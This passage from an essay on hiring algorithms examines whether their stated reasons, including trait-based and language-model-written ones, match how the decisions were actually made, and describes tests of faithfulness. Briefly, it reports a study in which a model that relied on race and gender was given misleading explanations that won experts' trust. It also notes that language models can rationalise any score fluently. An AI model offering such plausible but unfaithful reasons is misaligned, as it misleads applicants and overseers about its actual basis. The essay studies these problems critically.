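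The Delft system could have given a faithful reason for each decision with one more line of arithmetic per measurement. The reason would have been short, because most measurements would have contributed almost nothing and could have been left out.

### How much the transcripts mattered

The organisers' baseline models allow a more general test, because their accuracy can be compared with and without the transcripts. Escalante and colleagues describe two models that used only the words. The first counted how often each of the 5,000 most common words occurred, ignoring words such as "the". The second used a neural network trained on a large collection of books to turn a sentence into 4,800 numbers, so it could take some account of meaning and word order.

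The table shows their results for the invitation score. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| What the model used | Accuracy | Error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the average) | 0.8817 | – |
| Transcript, word counts | 0.8845 | 2% smaller |
| Transcript, sentence network | 0.8865 | 4% smaller |
| Sound and pictures | 0.9159 | 28.9% smaller |
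| Sound, pictures and transcript | 0.9162 | 29.2% smaller |

Using the transcript alone is slightly more accurate than guessing the average. Adding it to a model that already has the sound and pictures increases the improvement over guessing the average by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The transcript helps most with neuroticism and conscientiousness, where it raises accuracy by about 0.0015, and does not help with openness.

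There is therefore reason to be suspicious when the combined model's decision is explained by something in the transcript. For example, a second program might explain the model's decision to invite Amara by quoting her remark about lists. The quotation would be accurate, and planning ahead is a sensible thing to value in an employee. But a model given no transcript would have been almost as accurate across the test clips and would probably have given her a similar score. Unless someone shows that the remark changed her score, it probably made little difference.

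This is only a presumption. Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different information, as with the forest in the BU-NKU system. The combined model may use the transcript for things it could also have learned from the sound, such as hesitation. The words may also matter a great deal for a few clips and very little for the rest, which would barely change the average.

The last layer of the combined model computes a weighted sum of the features from the transcript, the sound and the pictures, so one could add up the transcript's part for each clip. If that part were close to zero for Amara, no quotation could be the reason for her invitation. If it were large, one would still need to find out which words were responsible, because the 4,800 numbers describe her sentences as a whole.

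### Why words may matter more in a real interview

The contest data were almost ideally suited to making words look irrelevant, so these results don't show that what people say in interviews is unimportant.

Many of the speakers were talking about make-up or their day, and a 15-second clip could easily begin in the middle of a story. None of them were answering an interviewer's questions, and no two had to respond to the same question, so it is hard to compare what they said. The workers were asked to judge personality, not competence, and had no job description to compare the speakers' words with.

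A real interviewer might ask an accountant how she would handle a missing invoice, and a wrong answer can end the interview even if she gives it pleasantly. The model's training data included no cases like this. It contained only 6,000 clips with a few dozen words each, and the model was also limited by the language technology of its time.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2017) collected material closer to an interview, recording 1,891 monologue interview videos with 260 online workers. Experts from a large assessment company rated the speakers' personality and judged whether to recommend hiring them. The videos average about two minutes (63 hours in total), eight times as long as a ChaLearn clip. Comparing models with and without transcripts on videos like these would be a fairer test of whether words matter.

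Even with the contest data, the result depends partly on the model. Malik and Goecke left out the clips with middling scores and correctly predicted the yes-or-no invitation from words alone in 66.5% of cases. The words therefore contain some information about the observers' choices, though far less than the faces do.

### Models that only read

Another group of systems uses only text, so a reason that cites the transcript at least refers to the right kind of input. Before general-purpose language models took over this work, researchers trained a separate model for each task.

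One of these, *Towards Job Screening and Personality Traits Estimation From Video Transcriptions* (Bounab, Oussalah and colleagues, 2023), used the contest's transcripts. It compared several ways of representing the words and reached 89.10% for the invitation score and an average of 89% for the traits. On the contest's measure, 89.10% means the error was about 8% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. That is twice the improvement of the organisers' best transcript model, and slightly better than the Delft system's contest version, which also used the face. Sound and pictures achieved 29%, so better language technology had closed only a small part of the gap.

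The largest system, described in *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* (Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2022), used written interviews. All three researchers worked for Sapia, which sells interviews by online chat. Applicants answer five to seven questions, such as how they once helped their team, and write an average of 110 words per answer. A full interview is about 15 to 20 times as long as the transcript of a ChaLearn clip.

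The researchers created InterviewBERT by taking BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and training it further on more than three million interview answers. About 58,000 applicants had also filled in a questionnaire about their own personality, and the researchers trained the system to predict these self-ratings from the answers. The questionnaire used HEXACO, a model with six traits that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. A trait reason from this system is therefore a claim about how applicants describe themselves, not about their apparent personality, which an observer would have to rate.

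The correlation between predicted and self-rated traits averaged 0.37, ranging from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.45 for openness. At the average, the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in the self-ratings. If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, an applicant whom the system places in the upper half on a trait has about a 62% chance of being in the upper half by her own rating. This accuracy is useful for finding patterns among thousands of applicants, but it is a weak basis for telling one of them that her answers show a lack of conscientiousness.

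The extra training on interviews improved results only modestly. On the same data, a method based on word frequencies and topics averaged 0.333. Dai and colleagues mention that an earlier study by two of them reached 0.387 on similar data by applying the simpler method to all of an applicant's answers joined together. They prefer the newer system partly because they consider it explainable.

Dai and colleagues' explanations are a form of quoted passage. BERT uses a mechanism called attention, which weights the words in a text when it computes what each word means in context. They colour the words by weight, so that a recruiter can see which received the most attention when the system estimated, say, an applicant's extraversion. They show four such pictures, for two applicants, and call the explanations reasonable.

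A dark word in one of these pictures received a lot of attention, but it is unclear whether the word raised the extraversion score, lowered it or left it unchanged. The attention weights also come from InterviewBERT, which turns each answer into 768 numbers. A random forest then predicts the trait from these numbers, and its prediction may not depend on whatever the dark words contributed. Deleting the dark words and measuring the change in the score would be a more direct test, but Dai and colleagues do not report one.

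Their own figures show why such a test matters. The correlation between answer length and emotionality is only 0.02 when applicants rate themselves, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when the system predicts their ratings. The system seems to treat length, or something that goes with it, as a slight sign of emotionality. A picture with a few coloured words would not reveal this, because length is a property of the whole answer. The recruiter would see a quotation about feelings when part of the reason was that the applicant had written a lot.

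General-purpose language models have since made specially trained systems like InterviewBERT less necessary. They can read a whole interview, rate the applicant and give a reason with quotations, without any training on personality labels. Their quotations are much more fluent and relevant than a set of coloured words, which makes them more plausible but no more faithful to how the model reached its rating.

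## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

A trait or a quotation from a transcript can persuade a recruiter even if it didn't affect the score. The organisers of the 2017 contest graded such reasons by having experts read them.

### What the jury graded

The jurors were experts in psychological behaviour analysis, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision. Escalante and colleagues chose a few clips to represent the range of trait and invitation scores, and the jurors rated each team's explanations from 0 to 5 on five criteria. They rated clarity, explainability and soundness for each clip, and model interpretability and creativity for the system as a whole. For the last two, they could also consider a video in which the team described its method.

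| Criterion | The jurors' question | BU-NKU | Delft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the text understandable and in proper English? | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Explainability | Does it give relevant explanations of the hiring decision? | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | Are the explanations rational, and do they seem scientific or related to cues that psychologists use? | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Model interpretability | Do they help the reader understand how the model works? | 3.83 | 2.40 |
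| Creativity | How original are they? | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Mean | | 3.56 | 3.16 |

The organisers declared a tie. Wicaksana and Liem report that the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. The jurors disagreed most about the clarity of the Delft reports, where their marks had a standard deviation of 1.43.

None of the criteria required changing an input and seeing whether the decision changed. A juror could judge whether agreeableness is relevant to hiring, but not whether the model had used it. For soundness, jurors judged whether explanations "seem" scientific, which is a matter of plausibility.

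Model interpretability is the criterion closest to faithfulness. BU-NKU's explanations got a higher mark for it than Delft's, even though the Delft system's weighted sums are easier to trace than the BU-NKU forest. The jurors may have found a few lines about traits easier to follow than a long list of measurements.

Suppose a third team had submitted a program that ignores its own model and writes "due to high apparent agreeableness and conscientiousness" about everyone it invites. This text is clear, relevant and consistent with psychology, so it could have earned good marks on the first three criteria. Inspecting the code might have exposed the program, and teams competing for prizes had to submit their code, but none of the five marks depended on inspecting it.

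Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Escalante and colleagues write that explainability requires user studies. The two positions are compatible if user studies measure whether an explanation is clear and useful, and another test measures whether it is true.

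### How people explain their own choices

Research on how people explain their own decisions makes it doubtful that even experienced recruiters would recognise a false reason when they read one.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

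In another of their examples, participants read a long file about a woman applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, that she had excellent grades, or that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on several qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. The researchers could compare these reports with each fact's real influence, which they measured from the differences in ratings between groups who had read different files.

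The reports were reasonably accurate for ratings of her intelligence, but for her other qualities they were almost unrelated to how the facts in the file had really influenced the ratings. The reports closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file and had only said how such facts would affect someone. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by consulting a shared theory of what counts as a sensible reason.

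Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that this sets an unfair standard, because a participant who sees only one version of a file cannot observe how a different version would have affected her rating. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to a juror who reads one explanation of one decision.

In a later experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this difficulty by changing the outcome of a choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons, and some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

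These findings show that people can give sincere and sensible explanations of their own decisions that are false, though they don't show that people never know their reasons. A juror who asks whether a trait reason is sound will probably judge it by the same shared theories that participants used to explain themselves, so an invented reason that fits those theories will pass.

### Empty and misleading explanations

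An explanation can sometimes have an effect even when it has no content. Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) had an experimenter ask people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When she had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none (24% agreed in each case), while the real one persuaded 42%. People apparently pay more attention to a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient, and a recruiter with 300 clips to get through may find it little trouble to agree.

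Malin Eiband, Daniel Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups, used a program that recommends food. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got sentences that looked like explanations but contained no information. The empty sentences produced about as much trust as the real explanations. This result is suggestive at best, because with only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

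*"How do I fool you?"*, a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, is more worrying for hiring. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, then produced misleading explanations that mentioned only other facts about the defendant. The explanations still predicted the model's decisions accurately, which is possible when those facts are correlated with race and gender. Participants with legal training were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations.

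Checking whether explanations lead people to better decisions would not show whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case in settings such as a court, where a judge may act on what she believes the model's reasoning was.

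### One applicant, two systems

A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. Suppose two systems write the same sentence about an applicant called Yusuf: "Invited because he seems conscientious, judging by the tidy desk behind him." Both give him 0.70 for conscientiousness, 0.58 for agreeableness, the average of 0.50 for the other traits, and an invitation score of 0.62. Both invite everyone who scores above 0.55. (All the numbers are invented.)

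One system has the sequential design described earlier, in which the trait scores alone determine the invitation score. It gives conscientiousness a weight of 0.5 and agreeableness a weight of 0.25:

$$0.50 + 0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.50) + 0.25 \times (0.58 - 0.50) = 0.62$$

The other has the parallel design, so it computes the traits and the invitation separately from the same features of the picture. Yusuf's smile adds 0.11 to his invitation score and his desk adds 0.01.

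In both systems, the desk adds 0.16 to his conscientiousness score and the smile adds 0.04. The part of the sentence about the desk therefore correctly explains the trait score in both, but only the sequential system used that score in deciding to invite him.

| Change | Invitation score, sequential | Invitation score, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Cover the desk | 0.54 | 0.61 |
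| Cover everything except the desk | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Set conscientiousness to the average | 0.52 | 0.62 |

### Removing the evidence, or keeping only the evidence

If the desk was important, covering it should lower the invitation score. If it was enough on its own, covering everything else should make little difference. Researchers who study language models call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With *s* for the score, *x* for the whole input and *r* for the cited evidence, one can write them as

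$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r \text{ alone})$$

A good reason has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. The desk has a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.04 for the sequential system. For the parallel system, the values are 0.01 and 0.11, so the desk explains very little of that system's decision. The sequential system would still reject Yusuf if the desk were removed from its input.

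The tester has to look at the invitation score. Covering the desk lowers the conscientiousness score from 0.70 to 0.54 in both systems, so a tester who looked only at the trait scores would wrongly conclude that the sentence is equally true of both.

Removing a real reason from the input can make it look unimportant if the input also contains a substitute for it. If either a tidy desk or an ironed shirt is enough for a high score, covering just one changes nothing, and a tester might conclude that neither matters. Removal can also make a reason look more important than it is when two things affect the score only in combination. Methods of this kind rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not endorse.

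A more basic problem is that the altered clip may look unlike anything the model has seen before. If a grey rectangle replaces the untidy desk behind a man's shoulder, the model's response may reflect the strangeness of the rectangle rather than the desk's absence. The problem is worse in the sufficiency test, where everything except the desk is grey.

Researchers have tried several remedies, and each brings in a problem of its own.

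- A tester can replace the tidy desk with a realistic untidy one. This gives a believable picture, but the edit may also change the lighting or make Yusuf look poorer.
- Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) remove the supposedly important parts from all the training data and train the model again. If its accuracy hardly falls, those parts were not needed. The gaps no longer surprise the model, but it is a new model, which may have learned to use something else.
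- Xu Zheng, Farhad Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, continue training the existing model on inputs with random gaps, then remove only a random share of the cited evidence at a time. To check the method, they took explanations and made them worse by known amounts. Their measure put these in the right order more reliably than earlier measures did. It still tests a slightly altered model.

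Some systems include a removal test in the explanation. Escalante and colleagues review a self-driving-car system by Kim and Canny that first highlights the parts of the road scene it attends to, then filters out those that do not influence its output. An interview system could similarly drop any quotation whose removal leaves the score unchanged.

### Changing the trait score

To test the rest of the sentence, we replace Yusuf's conscientiousness score with the average and recompute the invitation decision. In the sequential system, his invitation score falls to 0.52 and he is no longer invited. The decision doesn't change in the parallel system, because no later step uses the conscientiousness score.

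This intervention does not require an unnatural picture, but it can produce an unnatural set of traits. Someone with high scores on four traits rarely has a very low score on the fifth, and the last step may behave oddly for combinations that were rare in training. The intervention also tests the effect of the score, not of the trait it is named after. If the brightness of Yusuf's room leaks into the score, for instance, lowering the score also removes some of the effect of the brightness.

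A defender of the parallel system might say that the test is unfair to it. The network could represent conscientiousness in its shared features, and overwriting the output leaves those features alone. One could instead change the features just enough to lower the conscientiousness score by 0.20. If **w**_C and **w**_I are the weights that turn the features into the conscientiousness and invitation scores, the smallest such change alters the invitation by

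$$-0.20 \times \frac{\mathbf{w}_I \cdot \mathbf{w}_C}{\mathbf{w}_C \cdot \mathbf{w}_C}$$

With one feature for the desk and one for the smile, **w**_C is (0.16, 0.04) and **w**_I is (0.01, 0.11). The fraction is 0.0060/0.0272, or 0.22, so Yusuf's invitation score falls by 0.044. About three quarters of that fall comes from the smile, which the change also weakened because the smile contributes a little to conscientiousness. The test therefore shows that the two scores share some features, but it does not show that an estimate of conscientiousness influenced the invitation.

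### Agreement with a simple rule

A reason can also be a rule, such as "people who seem conscientious get an invitation". The rule is then a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the system on new clips. Fidelity must be measured against the system's answers. The BU-NKU tree's 94.2% doesn't measure it, because that figure compares the tree with observers' labels. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should also account for the system's mistakes.

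High fidelity is easy to achieve when applicants' traits are correlated. Suppose that among 1,000 new applicants, 800 have both a tidy desk and a smile or neither, and 200 have only one.

| Applicants | Rule agrees with the sequential system | Rule agrees with the parallel system |
|---|---|---|
| Desk and smile point the same way (800) | 800 | 800 |
| Desk and smile point opposite ways (200) | 170 | 20 |
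| All (1,000) | 970, or 97% | 820, or 82% |

The rule agrees with the parallel system 82% of the time, but it is wrong nine times out of ten when the desk and smile suggest opposite decisions. Only these applicants can show which cue the system follows. The trait labels in the ChaLearn data are so strongly correlated that a test on ordinary clips would contain few such cases, so a tester should look for them deliberately.

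### Predicting new decisions

A final test, forward simulation, measures whether a stated reason helps people predict what the system will do. In the version Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and its explanation, but not the model, and guess its decision.

This version would be far too easy for interview reasons. BU-NKU's sentences put the favourable traits after "due to" when the answer is yes, so anyone can tell the decision from the wording. A better design would give two groups of recruiters the same 20 applicants and decisions, but show only one group the reasons. Both groups would then predict the system's decisions on 20 new applicants without seeing any reasons. The difference in accuracy between the groups would measure how much the first group had learned from the reasons.

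Some of the new applicants should be edited versions of old ones. A recruiter who believes the sentence about Yusuf will predict that he would lose his invitation if his desk were messy, which is true of the sequential system but not the parallel one. She might predict decisions about ordinary applicants well with either system, for the same reason that the simple rule does. The results also depend on the recruiters, who may ignore a strange but faithful reason and rely on common sense.

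Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a test of stability, which assumes that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs. If the clip started one second later and the scores stayed the same, the stated reason should stay the same too. A reason that changes is suspect, but passing the test proves little, since a program that always prints "seems agreeable" would also pass.

The 2026 MM-OCEAN dataset lets researchers check whether the cues a model cites for a personality rating are really in the video, but not whether those cues led to the rating. The check can catch a model that invents a smile. The parallel system would pass, though, because Yusuf's desk really is tidy.

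### What the models respond to

Researchers have applied some of these methods to models trained on the First Impressions clips, though mostly to the trait scores and not to the invitation.

In *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017) used a network that combines pictures and sound. They moved a grey square of 10 by 10 pixels across the first frame of a clip, four pixels at a time, and measured how much the five trait scores changed while the sound stayed the same. Covering parts of the face changed the scores most. Which part mattered most varied a great deal between clips, and in some clips background objects also mattered, though less.

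They then covered whole regions in the first frame of all the test clips. On average, hiding the background raised extraversion scores and lowered conscientiousness scores, while hiding the skin lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness scores. The "background" was everything outside the parts of the head and neck that the software had labelled, so it included clothes, hands and arms as well as the room. Averaging also hides effects that differ in direction between people. If covering the mouth raises one person's score and lowers another's, the changes cancel out, although the mouth mattered for both.

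They also removed 100 narrow frequency bands between 50 and 3,000 Hz from the sound, one at a time. Removing low frequencies affected the scores for all five traits, and removing high frequencies affected all except extraversion and openness. These results could help check a claim that an impression came from the voice, but an explanation like "because of the frequencies around 200 Hz" would be of little use to a recruiter.

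Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, examined a network that uses only pictures. At each location in a frame, they added up the responses of the network's last picture-processing layer, using the same weights the network uses to compute a trait score. The resulting map shows how much each part of the frame contributed to the score. They made maps for the 50 frames with the highest predicted score on each trait. In 72.8% of the maps, at least nine tenths of the most active area lay on the face.

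The maps for different traits showed no significant differences when the analysis was repeated with cropped faces. The network used the eyes and mouth for all five traits. This fits the strong correlations between the traits and is a reason to doubt any explanation that assigns each trait a different part of the face. But the maps only show which parts of the face supported a prediction, so two traits could still depend on different details of the same mouth.

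Ventura and colleagues also trained a network on faces alone. Its average accuracy on the traits was 0.912, compared with 0.909 for whole frames and 0.913 for the original system, which used both pictures and sound. The face therefore contains nearly all the information these networks can use. However, a network trained on whole frames could still use other parts of the image, such as a bookshelf, even if they add no information beyond what the face provides.

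### Recognising the room

These experiments are harder to interpret because 84% of the test clips come from a video that also supplied a training clip. Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019), in *Background Hardly Matters*, argue that masking results on such clips may reflect a network's memory of training images. If the network recognises a woman's kitchen, covering it will change her score, even though a similar kitchen would not help the network rate a stranger.

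They therefore divided the clips again so that no video appears in more than one set, with 6,744 clips for training, 1,580 for validation and 1,676 for testing. They trained three networks on four kinds of picture: the face, the background with the face blanked out, both together, and the entire frame.

The face was clearly more informative than the background in all three networks. Adding the background to the face made the predictions worse in all three, and significantly so in two. The background may still be useful, because it predicted the labels to some extent on its own, though some of that may come from clothes or posture, since the blanking removed only a box around the face. To combine face and background, Ras and colleagues kept two trained networks fixed and trained only a last layer on top, using clips that both networks had already learned from. The background network may have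 been more accurate on those clips than on new ones, which would have led the last layer to give it too much weight.

Nobody has measured how much recognising videos helped the contest entries, but it could have helped a lot. Escalante and colleagues report that the invitation labels of clips from the same video have an average standard deviation of 0.064. If those labels are roughly normally distributed, two of them differ by about 0.07 on average. A program that recognised a test clip's video and copied the label of one training clip from it would therefore have an error of about 0.07 on such clips, compared with the winning entry's 0.079 over the whole test set.

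The organisers also tested a simplified version of the BU-NKU system that saw only the face and scene from the first frame of each clip. It got 71.15% of the yes-or-no invitations right, compared with 77.10% for the full system, which used all the frames and the sound. Since guessing would be right about half the time, the simplified version achieved almost four fifths of the full system's advantage over guessing from a single still picture.

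An explanation that cites a person's lively expressions or fluent speech refers to things a still picture cannot show, yet for many clips a system could reach the same answer without them. Part of the 71.15% may come from memory, though, because a video can easily be recognised from its first frame. The full system may also reach the same answers differently, using movement and voice where the simplified one used the scene. Only a test on the full system could settle that, for instance by freezing the picture on the first frame and muting the sound.

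If a system does recognise rooms, the faithful reason for some of its decisions would be that the room looks like the kitchen of someone observers liked. A jury would not have rated that reason highly for soundness.

### Readable models instead of explained ones

This testing is necessary because the decision and the explanation come from different processes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should design models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start.

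In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2021) defines a black box as a formula too complicated to understand or proprietary. An interpretable model is constrained, in ways specific to its field, so that its computations are easier to understand. Her example of the harm black boxes can cause is Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. People have a chance to notice a wrong entry if they can follow the calculation.

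Her main argument concerns surrogate explanations. A surrogate that agreed with the black box in every case could be used in its place. One that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell which group their case is in. By this argument, the BU-NKU team should have let its tree make the decisions.

The usual reply is that the black box is more accurate. Escalante and colleagues write that transparent models "trade off accuracy", but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. In a talk, Rudin (2020) adds that people who understand a model can find its faults and end up with a more accurate one. Her claim is strongest for data in which each value is meaningful by itself, such as a person's age or number of arrests, unlike the individual pixels of an image.

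The contest results partly support each side. Bekhouche and colleagues lost little accuracy by basing the decision on five named scores, but the Delft team lost a lot by computing everything from simple measurements. A five-score system would only partly satisfy Rudin, because it doesn't explain how it gets from a face to "conscientious".

According to Rudin's 2020 talk, the explanations that come with interpretable models are faithful to what the models compute. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation. Their example is attention, the weighting of words that Dai and colleagues used to explain personality predictions. Researchers had considered attention interpretable by design until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect a model's reasons.

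This objection has less force for a weighted sum of five scores, because anyone can recompute Yusuf's 0.62 by hand and there is no hidden step for the explanation to misdescribe. But the score called "conscientiousness" may not measure conscientiousness, and the sentence may misreport the sum. The Delft reports show that the second problem is real, since their notes on what matters are the same for everyone.

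### Whether faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg think it has become too easy to show that an explanation is unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it leaves something out, and with enough effort someone will find an input where the two differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its purpose.

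They suggest grading it by model and task, since a method might work well for film reviews and badly for answering questions. They also suggest grading it by region of the input, down to a single case, since a method that fails in general may be reliable for certain kinds of applicant. They leave other researchers the challenge of working out the exact measures and the level that counts as sufficient.

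The grade for a whole system is of limited use to an applicant. Even if a company knows that its trait reasons pass an intervention test for 90% of applicants, Yusuf doesn't know whether his own reason is among them. A grade for each case would help him more, and in a sequential system it takes little computation. The program can set the cited trait to the average, recompute the score, and print the reason only if the decision changes. For some applicants no single trait will pass, because several small advantages added up, and the program would have to print that instead.

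The argument for degrees also seems to confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. "Replacing your conscientiousness score with the average would lower your invitation score from 0.62 to 0.52" leaves out most of what the sequential system did with Yusuf's clip, but it is completely true. "You were invited because you seem conscientious" covers more and is harder to verify. An explanation can clearly account for more or less of a decision, but a narrow claim about what happens when one number changes is either right or wrong, and the company can check it before sending it to him.

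## Reasons written by language models

A single general-purpose language model can read a transcript, name the applicant's traits, give a score and write the reason. In that case, a tester can no longer set conscientiousness to the average and recompute the score, because the trait is a word in the model's text rather than an input to a known formula.

### Three orders of work

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on the text before it, so the order of the reason and the score matters. In the table, *x* is the transcript, *r* is the reason and *s* is the score. *P* is the model that gives the score, and *Q* is a second model.

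| Order | How the text arises | What one can claim without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then score | $r \sim P(r \mid x)$, then $s \sim P(s \mid x, r)$ | The reason could have affected the score |
| Score, then reason | $s \sim P(s \mid x)$, then $r \sim P(r \mid x, s)$ | The reason did not affect the score, though it may describe what did |
| Second model explains | $s \sim P(s \mid x)$, then $r \sim Q(r \mid x, s)$ | The reason is an outsider's guess about the first model |

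Suppose Amara describes her evening lists in a transcript, and a model writes that she plans ahead, then gives her 8 out of 10. The written reason may have raised her score, or it may have had no effect, since the score also depends directly on the transcript. To find out, one can change the reason to "she rambles", leave the transcript alone and let the model continue from there. If the score stays at 8, the reason had no effect. If the score falls, the reason mattered, but something the model didn't mention may have led it to write that reason. For example, Amara's name could lead the model to write a kinder assessment, which could then raise her score.

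When a model gives a job candidate, Amara, a score of 8 before explaining it, a recruiter can change the 8 to a 3 and ask for the reason again. If the model explains the 3 just as smoothly, its reasons follow the score, and the recruiter can learn little from them about how the model chose the 8.

A second model that gives reasons for the first model's decision is like the friend who inferred from Ines's past dinners that she picks the cheapest place. It has the transcript and the score but not the first model's computation. Its guess may be right, and researchers can test the guess by changing the cited evidence and running the first model again.

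### An hour's interview and 25 choices

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how much a language model can learn about a person from a long transcript. A language model interviewed 46 adults, who typed their answers for about an hour. It asked ten core questions on subjects such as fears, stress and value conflicts, then three to five follow-up questions about something the person had said. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to follow a rule or aim for the better outcome.

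GPT-5 predicted each person's answers from their interview transcript. For every dilemma it wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, its choice, up to two word-for-word quotations, and its confidence, in that order. The prompt told it to use only the interview and not to make anything up. This format mixes two of the orders above. The reasoning could affect the choice, but the list of quotations came too late to do so, although GPT-5 already had the quoted passages in the transcript.

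| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the complete interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer, without a model | 40.7% |

The interview made no reliable difference. According to Su and colleagues, the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, the tailored ones were no better (40.2% against 39.4%).

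To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the other 15%, it found that GPT-5 had overlooked or misread usable evidence.

Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out traits rather than "decision policies", the rules by which someone settles a particular conflict. A woman may truthfully call herself loyal, but this doesn't tell us whether she would report a friend who falsifies his expenses, because she may also feel loyal to her employer.

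This conclusion has better support for decision policies than for traits. With the follow-up questions, GPT-5 identified within two guesses which of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types a person had for 25 of the 46 people, up from 15 without them. The share of Big Five traits it correctly placed as high or low rose only from 60.4% to 61.7%, which could easily be chance. Su and colleagues themselves treat the personality results as supporting evidence.

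Participants' answers to the dilemmas may also have been hard to predict from any interview. Five pairs of questions posed the same conflict in two different forms, and participants took the same side in only 33% of the pairs, so the transcripts may have lacked some information because participants had no consistent preference to reveal.

Many reasons for hiring someone go from an impression, such as "she seems conscientious", to a prediction about what she would do at work. The study bears on that inference. GPT-5 could write such an inference and support it with the person's own words, but it predicted people's choices no better with the interview than without it. The study did not examine whether observers would invite these people to a job interview, which a model might predict much better.

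### How well language models score interviews

Employers usually want a score that agrees with competent judges or predicts performance. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared language models with human resources managers on transcripts of spoken interviews. GPT-4 Turbo's average marks were close to the managers' (2.44 against 2.16 for fluency, 2.17 against 2.35 for grammar). But its marks for individual transcripts correlated at most moderately with the managers', except on tone and politeness, so a model can match managers' average marks and still rank candidates differently.

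*LLMs Personality* reports that language models matched or beat a purpose-built model at rating personality from simulated video interviews of 685 people, without any training on the task. Accuracy varied between traits, however, and the models' scores were not stable enough when they rated the same interview again. This also affects the reasons, so if Amara gets an 8 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday, Monday's reason explains only one of the scores the model might have given. But *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tested ways of scoring open-ended answers against people's self-ratings and found that models without task-specific training did worst.

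*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* tested chatbot interviews. The model's trait scores agreed moderately with human raters' and helped predict how far people go beyond their formal duties at work, even when their self-rated personality was already known. The ChaLearn data lack this kind of outside evidence. However, like the ChaLearn labels, the scores distinguished poorly between traits, so they give little support to a reason that cites conscientiousness rather than agreeableness.

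Rewording an answer can also change the result. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a language model write interview answers in three styles with the same content. In an early trial, 27 sets of three counted as equivalent. Simple scoring gave all three versions the same recommendation in 23 of those sets, and a method that first classified the evidence did so in 25. These figures are only a rough guide, because equivalence was determined from another language model's annotations and no real applicants took part.

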